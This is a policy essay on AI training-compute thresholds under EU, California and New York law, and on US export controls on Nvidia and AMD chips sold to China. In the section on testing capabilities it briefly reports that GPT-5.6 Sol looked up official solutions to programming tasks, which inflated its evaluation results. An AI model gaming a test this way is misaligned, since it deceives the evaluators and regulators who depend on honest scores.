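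A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission counts a change as significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

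Few companies have reached a third of the original model's training compute so far, but Cursor probably has. Cursor says it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model. The combined training compute would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if the base model took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. Cursor could still argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose.

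### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish a simpler report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models had been trained with more than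 10²⁶ operations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the risk and insurance publisher IRMI. It has the same compute threshold as SB 53 and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, also counts later training of an existing model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, but that list doesn't include companies that fine-tune them. Read literally, the counting rule in both states could make a company responsible for a frontier model after a small amount of fine-tuning, if the original model was already above the threshold.

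The first version of the RAISE Act went further on distillation, covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, almost as many as V3's entire pretraining used. Training an existing small model on a larger one's answers takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not have covered most distillation unless it also counted the small model's pretraining. Legislators later removed the rule, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

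President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had earlier used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government until his successor revoked it. Epoch AI notes that the order counted the compute used for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
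| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts | counts |
| Writing synthetic data | counts unless the data are public | not specified | not specified |
| Training a teacher model | excluded | not specified | not specified; rule on distilled models dropped |
| Modifying another company's model | new duties if the change takes over a third of the original compute | original training counts towards the total | original training counts towards the total |
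| Revenue | no test | over $500 million for most duties | over $500 million for most duties |

### Four reasoning models under these rules

| Model | Estimated total, FLOP | Above the EU threshold? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly all of it Meta's | yes, but Nvidia probably has no new duties | no |
| Phi-4-reasoning | about 10²⁴ | no | no |
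| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | unclear | no |

*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, gives the figure for R1, which is consistent with estimates of the compute used for V3's pretraining and R1's reinforcement learning. Even Epoch AI's higher figure of 4 × 10²⁴ is well below the threshold. When R1 came out, it performed about as well as o1, so a model can be close to the best of its time without being presumed to have systemic risk.

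Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the Commission's test, Nvidia would have become responsible for a new model only if it had used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP itself. Its reinforcement learning used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than an eightieth of that amount, and its other training is unlikely to have made up the difference. Yet the reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond by almost 10 points, enough to overtake R1. A test based on the share of compute can therefore miss a modification that greatly improves a model's reasoning.

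Microsoft pretrained the 14-billion-parameter base model for Phi-4-reasoning on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for the base model added about a quarter of that, bringing the total to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The reasoning training added very little. Including the compute used to train the OpenAI models that generated much of the data might raise the total a great deal, but none of these laws clearly counts it.

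### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek gives "more than 32T" tokens for the pretraining of its V4 models. For V4-Pro, the lower limit is

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports elsewhere, the estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model therefore crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if the other compute that counts toward it adds more than 3 to 6 percent. For V3.2, DeepSeek's post-training compute was more than 10 percent of its pretraining compute. Adding 10 percent for V4-Pro would bring its total to between 1.03 and 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

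But much of that training may not count, because DeepSeek again trained specialist models and then distilled their skills into the final one. If the specialists are teachers in the Commission's sense, the Commission excludes the compute used to train them, and only the final stage counts. With 33 trillion pretraining tokens, the final model would have to train on about 760 billion tokens that it generated itself to cross the threshold, which is probably more than R1's reinforcement learning involved. However, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and DeepSeek trained the specialists for that purpose.

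The pretraining estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP isn't precise enough to decide the question either. The simple formula leaves out attention, the computation that relates tokens to one another, which may have added about 13 percent for V3. The addition is probably smaller for V4, which handles long texts with much less arithmetic, but about 6 percent would be enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also allows a 30 percent margin of error, so the estimate would be acceptable if the true value were anywhere between about 6.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

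If V4-Pro crossed the threshold, DeepSeek could contest the presumption. The Commission would then consider how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and how well it performs. An excess of a few percent would be weak evidence, so benchmark scores would matter more. V4-Pro was only a few months behind the best models at release.

### Epoch AI's three issues

Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind raise three objections to existing compute thresholds. Google has to comply with such rules, so the DeepMind writers have a stake in them, but much of the evidence comes from other companies.

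One argument is that some kinds of training improve a model far more per FLOP than others. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and 50 percent on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed almost nothing. This comparison assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain comes from o1 thinking longer when it answers.

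If early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining, a reasoning model just under 10²⁵ FLOP could do as well at mathematics and science as an ordinary model of nearly 10²⁶. A threshold chosen with ordinary models in mind would therefore be about ten times more permissive for these abilities. Giving reinforcement learning a higher fixed weight in the compute total would not solve this, because the gain depends on the base model, the task and how close the model already is to its maximum performance.

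Another objection is that the sum of pretraining and post-training compute leaves out other uses, such as training teacher models and reward models. The EU's rules only partly address this, since they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exclude teacher and reward models. New methods also make it less clear what to count. For example, Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading rules.

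The remaining objection is that tools such as a web browser or a programming environment make a model more capable without any further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the underlying model much better at programming.

Epoch AI points out that regulators could account for better pretraining algorithms by updating the threshold periodically. This works less well when the training process changes, because nobody knows how much each new method contributes or how the methods interact.

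### Whether longer thinking defeats a threshold

Toby Ord made a related argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If more thinking can substitute for more training, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. He suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

**effective compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute**

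A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like a model trained with 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute. That is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷, and it is above even the American threshold. Someone could pay for this much inference compute on only a few important tasks.

Ord acknowledged that the methods of the time often stopped helping long before reaching such multipliers, but he expected developers to raise that limit quickly. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach the same score. He wrote the study as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed its own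 compute thresholds, but he doesn't speak for the institute.

Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla reports that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as many tokens. His own token counts give the smaller ratio, so longer thinking may replace training compute more efficiently than he concludes. The increase in inference FLOP is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and do less arithmetic per token.

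Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree on the exchange rate between inference and training compute. If one order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, then matching one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference compute. They disagree on how far this rate holds. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as models used more tokens, for models from every half-year he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. On that evidence, longer thinking might make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, but probably not a thousandfold one.

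He had too little data to divide it by training compute, tokens and release date at the same time, and most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates. The number of tokens at which scores peaked also generally rose over time. Most importantly, he looked at single runs of each benchmark, not at repeated attempts with a way of picking the best. Repeated attempts are most useful when a program can check the result. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical hacking agent built on a model below the threshold that keeps testing attacks until one works. Ord's concern remains serious for tasks of that kind.

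A training-compute threshold would be hard to adapt to reasoning models. Including inference compute would make a model's legal status depend on how someone uses it. Ord suggests that the law could instead keep a high threshold for ordinary models and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from longer thinking. The lower threshold would cover R1 and V4-Pro, and Phi-4-reasoning would be close to it. Ord warns that such a rule would be more complicated and have less clear boundaries.

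Ruiloba Portilla also describes a second way around thresholds, in which developers let a model think for a long time, train a new model on the results and repeat the process. He finds that the conditions for this are in place, because models are getting smaller relative to the compute used to train them and the cost of running them is falling fast. He has no direct evidence that developers are doing it. European rules would count the compute used to generate the text in each round if the text stays private, but perhaps not the compute used to train the models that wrote it.

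### The case for a cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) accept that compute has become a weaker guide to capability but still consider it the best measure available before a model is released. A developer can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tends to single out the developers with the most money. Benchmark scores are not available before training, because there is no model to test.

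Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to mark a fixed level of capability. Compute doesn't have to predict capability exactly for this purpose. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork and can contest the decision. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so thresholds need a backup, such as the Commission's power to designate models.

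In comparisons across many models, scale still explains much of the progress at the frontier, which supports basing legal thresholds on training compute, although the estimates for individual models vary widely. A model that keeps up with the frontier through distillation or better methods is more likely to fall below a threshold. R1 fell below the EU threshold, and V4-Pro may have too.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

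As the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. At the same time, the compute needed for a given capability falls, so models below the threshold become more capable.

A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models should raise the threshold as training runs grow. To keep pace with the largest runs, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to rise to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP within three years. The AI Act allows the Commission to adjust its threshold, and the Commission doesn't regard the "most advanced" capabilities as a fixed level. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had.

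If an ability is dangerous no matter how many models have it, the threshold should fall as the compute needed to reach that ability falls. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will have the ability about two years later. If it falls 20-fold a year, as one MIRI researcher estimates for developers who are catching up, the gap is about nine months. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

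MIRI has proposed an international agreement with very low thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval for training above 10²² FLOP. The ban would have stopped the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. R1's reinforcement learning would have been close to the post-training limit, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's would have exceeded it.

Limits as low as 10²² FLOP are much harder to enforce than higher ones. At 25 percent utilisation, a training run of that size takes about 11,000 H100-hours, or 16 chips for a month. A regulator can keep track of the few companies that own tens of thousands of chips, but finding every group of 16 would require close control over the chips. If inspectors can't detect small clusters, lowering the threshold mostly burdens developers who obey the law.

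### Counting all development compute

Another option is to count everything a company spends on developing a model, including failed experiments and the training of its own teachers. That total is much larger than the final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training of released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
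|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before they went public. The cost of the training runs is much less certain. A rough estimate for a single video model makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total, and without that model final runs would account for about 12 percent of the company's spending.

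At these ratios, development costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. If the same ratios applied to DeepSeek's compute, developing V4-Pro would have taken between about 4 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That would put the model clearly above the EU threshold however one counts the specialists. But the ratio in FLOP is probably smaller than the ratio in dollars, which Denain and Wu measured, because chips sit idle more often in research and so do less arithmetic per dollar.

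Counting all compute would close the gap for a company that distils its own large model, but it would be hard to attribute that compute to particular models. Researchers may use what they learn from a failed experiment in five later models, and nobody knows the total before the work is done. Counting all compute would also do little about companies that copy from competitors. Denain and Wu note that a follower who learns what works can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. They therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

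Counting all development compute is more attractive if most new capabilities depend on a company's own experiments and teacher models. If followers get these capabilities mainly from published research and other companies' outputs, the rule would place most of the burden on the leading companies and fail to cover the followers.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Legislators can also base duties on the developer's size, so that the rules cover all advanced models from companies above a certain size, however they divide compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Epoch AI suggests this as a way to avoid arguments over what counts as training compute. Regulators could then examine how a company manages risk overall, including risks from models it uses only internally.

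The revenue tests in California and New York apply only to developers above the compute threshold, and they exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid most of the law. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under these laws if all its models are below the threshold.

Spending on compute would be a better measure than revenue of what a developer can build. Both MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than $100 million on research and development compute in a year, so a threshold at that level would include them. Spending is also easier to audit than FLOP, at least for publicly listed companies. But the threshold would have to change with the price of chips, and a company could avoid it by splitting its work among several firms unless the law counted affiliates together.

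Company rules work best if dangerous capabilities remain limited to a few large developers. The finding that most development spending lies outside the final training run supports such rules, because they can cover spending that rules for single models leave out. Cheap distillation and capable open models weaken the case for them, because a small company, or a group with no revenue, can then build on work that others have paid for.

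### Testing capabilities

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. The AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. Tests can show the effect of better data, reinforcement learning and distillation without anyone estimating the compute each one used. Testing is also the only one of these options that can distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one trained with the same compute.

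The AI Security Institute found that evaluation results can depend heavily on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do. Caparelli Piochi therefore proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will offer, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, developers would also have to keep records of the model's reasoning. The proposal suits companies that run their own models, but it suits open models less well because their users can choose any budget they can afford and add any tools.

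Tests of a model's capabilities come too late to influence the decision to train it. A low score may mean only that the evaluators didn't find the right way to use the model. A high score can also mislead, as when GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solutions to programming tasks. Thorough testing takes experts and a lot of compute, so regulators can't test every model developers release.

Regulators need a rule for choosing which models to test, and a training compute threshold can provide one. They could estimate how many dangerous models this rule would miss by testing a sample of models below the threshold, especially distilled models and those with long reasoning budgets. Compute would be a poor criterion if these models regularly matched the dangerous abilities of models above the threshold. If they rarely did, testing mainly the models above it would save much effort at little risk.

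## Controls on chips

Chip controls limit the chips a developer can get, whereas a threshold on training compute places duties on a developer that already has them. This reduces all the computation a developer can run, including failed experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users, so nobody has to decide which computation counts as training. But chip controls restrict harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and they work only if officials know where the chips are and who uses them.

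A developer's compute depends on how many chips it has and how much work each one does. A government can therefore limit the quality of chips, their number, or both. The United States began limiting chip quality in 2022 and added limits on quantity in 2026.

### Links, arithmetic and density

In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, and DeepSeek still found ways to train V3 on it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, stopped using link speed as a criterion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit.

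The 2023 rule measures arithmetic by total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per number**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length corrects for the fact that chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, whether calculated from its 16-bit peak (989.5 × 16) or its 8-bit peak (1,979 × 8). The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). The main restriction starts at a TPP of 4,800, so it covers the H100 and the H800 but not the H20.

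A limit on TPP alone would let a company split one restricted chip into several smaller ones, so the Bureau added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the aim was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The rule restricts chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a designer cut a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 750 mm² into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 6.4, and would still be restricted. If the designer cut it into four, each piece would have a TPP of 1,200, and this rule would not restrict it.

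The rule also has a lower tier for weaker chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

### What the H20 showed

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower tier's limit of 2,400. It also needs an area of more than 740 mm² to stay under the density limit of 3.2. The rule therefore allows a large chip with slow arithmetic, and it didn't restrict such a chip's memory bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100.

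The limit on arithmetic worked as intended for pretraining, where a developer needs about seven H20s to replace one H100. But an H20 generates rollouts about as fast as an H100 because of its memory bandwidth. Reasoning models generate long chains of thought both in training and in use, so a limit on arithmetic restricts them less than it restricts models that mainly need pretraining.

The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant licences.

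### The H200 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which followed in January, officials consider applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip is below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. The MI325X figures in the table come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

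| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed, but only for the newest chips. Nvidia's B300, at 8,000 GB/s, exceeds what the controls allow on bandwidth alone.

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That is roughly right for arithmetic speed, which is 6.7 times as high, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. In the earlier example of eight chips sharing a 32-billion-parameter model, each H200 could generate about 2,260 tokens a second, 24 percent more than an H20. Allowing H200 sales therefore helps Chinese developers much more with pretraining than with rollouts.

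The January rule also limits quantity. The total TPP of a product exported to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received since the product's launch. If US customers have received a million H200s, half a million may go to China. The limit applies to each product separately and rises with American purchases.

Exporters must also have an independent US laboratory test a sample from each shipment. They must describe how the buyer screens its customers and list any remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement to pass on models trained on them to users not named in the application.

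### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid export limits by renting chips in other countries. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* explains that data centres in countries such as Singapore could then buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

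A new rule ended this on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, as described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to a total TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 of these chips. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

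Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer might therefore try to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would be of little use for pretraining one large model but would work well for generating rollouts. Officials could argue, however, that data centres used to generate rollouts for the same model are linked.

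### Licences and shipments in December 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data reported by Reuters. Far fewer reached mainland China, largely because Beijing restricts imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips per company, outside the mainland.

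By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there had already passed the American controls.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer sending any. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November and soon returned, defended sales to China before Congress in December. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred.

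Even the small deliveries matter, because 10,000 H200s at 25 percent utilisation could do 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The chips that Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong in late 2026 had more than seven times the total TPP of the 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in DeepSeek's planned data centre.

### Is it enough to limit quality?

Supporters of quality limits can point out that weaker chips make large training runs slower and more expensive, while trade in less advanced products continues. Officials can also check a chip's specifications more easily than they can track thousands of chips after a sale.

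Evidence on replacing better chips with more chips supports part of this. In the earlier example of a pretraining run, the 34,800 H20s needed to replace 5,200 H100s would use more power and break down more often, but a rich company could buy that many. A limit on chip quality therefore raises the cost of a large run but doesn't prevent it, unless the chips are very weak.

A limit set at the level of the H200 is far too high to prevent a training run the size of Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run would need about 260,000 H200s for 90 days at 25 percent utilisation. The US approved more than three times as many chips in six months, though some may have been weaker than the H200. Beijing's restrictions and the difficulty of running such a large cluster were bigger obstacles than the quality of the chips.

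Some Chinese models come close to the American ones, but their developers may have had better chips than the rules allow. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest that developers trained these models on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, the models are weaker evidence that engineers can make up for poor hardware.

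### Limiting the total

A limit on total compute would also cover a company that buys many weaker chips. The case for such a limit is strong if, as DeepSeek's statements suggest, a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back more than chip quality does.

The think tank Institute for Progress estimates that China gets 24 percent of its AI compute from chips rented abroad and 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The smuggling figure is necessarily uncertain. If China lost both sources without replacing them, its AI compute would fall by a factor of about 1.9. Compute for the largest training runs grows by the same factor in under five months, so a single cut would soon matter less than a lasting limit on growth.

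Early signs suggest that the November rule has had an effect. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but hadn't done so, and Reuters reported that the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to rent capacity in Indonesia. Some distributors reportedly refuse to sell to anyone who rents computing power to Chinese companies, even below the legal limit. But models are often late for other reasons, and a few weeks is too little time to judge the rule.

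A limit on total TPP repeats the weakness of the 2023 rule on a larger scale, because TPP measures only arithmetic. A cap of 12 million TPP would allow 758 H100s or about 5,070 chips like the H20. The H20s would have eight times the total memory bandwidth and could generate roughly eight times as much text. A cap meant to cover reasoning models should therefore count memory bandwidth as well.

Any such limit also depends on enforcement. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. But according to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang acknowledged to lawmakers in December that some American AI chips had reached China against the rules (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang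 about national security*, 2026).

### Do controls speed up Chinese chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that banning chip sales to China forces Chinese companies to build competing products, while allowing sales keeps them dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, and Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wrote in January that selling chips to China would help the country's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

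DeepSeek's difficulties in moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips show that past sales created dependence. But Beijing restricted H200 imports while Washington was approving them, so Beijing now wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are available. Earlier controls may have contributed to this policy, and lifting them now wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

More demand also doesn't immediately produce more chips. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Telecom industry expert Xiang Ligang called these machines a remaining bottleneck in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that otherwise stresses Chinese progress. Huawei's 60 percent price rise for the 950DT also suggests that Huawei already has more buyers than chips. In the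 short term, controls on manufacturing equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in December 2024, probably affect Huawei's output more than Nvidia's absence from the market does. Over several years, the extra revenue and experience Huawei gains from that absence could matter a great deal.

Huang's objection is most convincing for inference. Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, and an analyst cited in the Global Times article says domestic chips can already handle many inference tasks. Keeping the H200 out of China mainly to slow inference would therefore create a market for Huawei where its chips are most competitive. Chinese developers can't replace the H200 as easily for pretraining.

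### Monitoring chips and limiting training

Several proposals would help governments locate large amounts of compute. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may include in its annual defence bill, would require advanced chips to verify their location and companies to report diversion. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but opposes making it compulsory. Location verification could detect a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, but wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

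Governments could also make owners register large clusters. President Biden's revoked executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. A cluster just below that limit could still do 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 25 percent utilisation, which is above the training thresholds in California and New York. That limit covers only the very largest sites. A lower one would cover more training runs but also many more companies and universities.

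MIRI's proposed agreement would limit training itself, capping post-training at 10²³ FLOP. At the utilisation Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, reaching that limit would take between 65 and 1,300 H800s running for 90 days, so inspectors would also have to check how quite small clusters were used.

### Work that needs few chips

Small-scale reinforcement learning and distillation are hard to stop with chip controls. The table shows how long known training runs would take on 758 H100s or H800s, the most that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule. The calculation assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips. The times for distillation and V4-Pro are estimates based on FLOP counts.

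| Training | Chip-hours | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 worked solutions | 7 | half a minute |
| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | about 900 | just over an hour |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 | 142,000 | 8 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 million | 5 months |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 7.8 million | 14 months |

The November rule can therefore slow the pretraining of a leading model, but not the kind of reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. The rule makes sense if strong base models remain scarce, or if competitive reinforcement learning will need far more compute than R1 did. The second condition is becoming more plausible. Cursor used several times as much compute after pretraining as its base model's developer had used for pretraining, which takes more than a few hundred chips.

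Registering only the largest clusters relies even more on these assumptions, because a developer could pretrain a model like V3 on a small fraction of an unregistered cluster. MIRI's limits are meant to cover smaller runs too, but Microsoft's reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the strictest limit. The limits depend on the assumption that such small runs add little danger as long as nobody trains stronger base models or teachers.

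Distillation depends on a stronger model's outputs, which the company selling them can restrict more easily than a chip regulator can. Small-scale reinforcement learning depends on a good base model, and developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs. The Biden administration's worldwide rule would have controlled exports of some models' parameters as well as chips, but the November rule removed the control on parameters.
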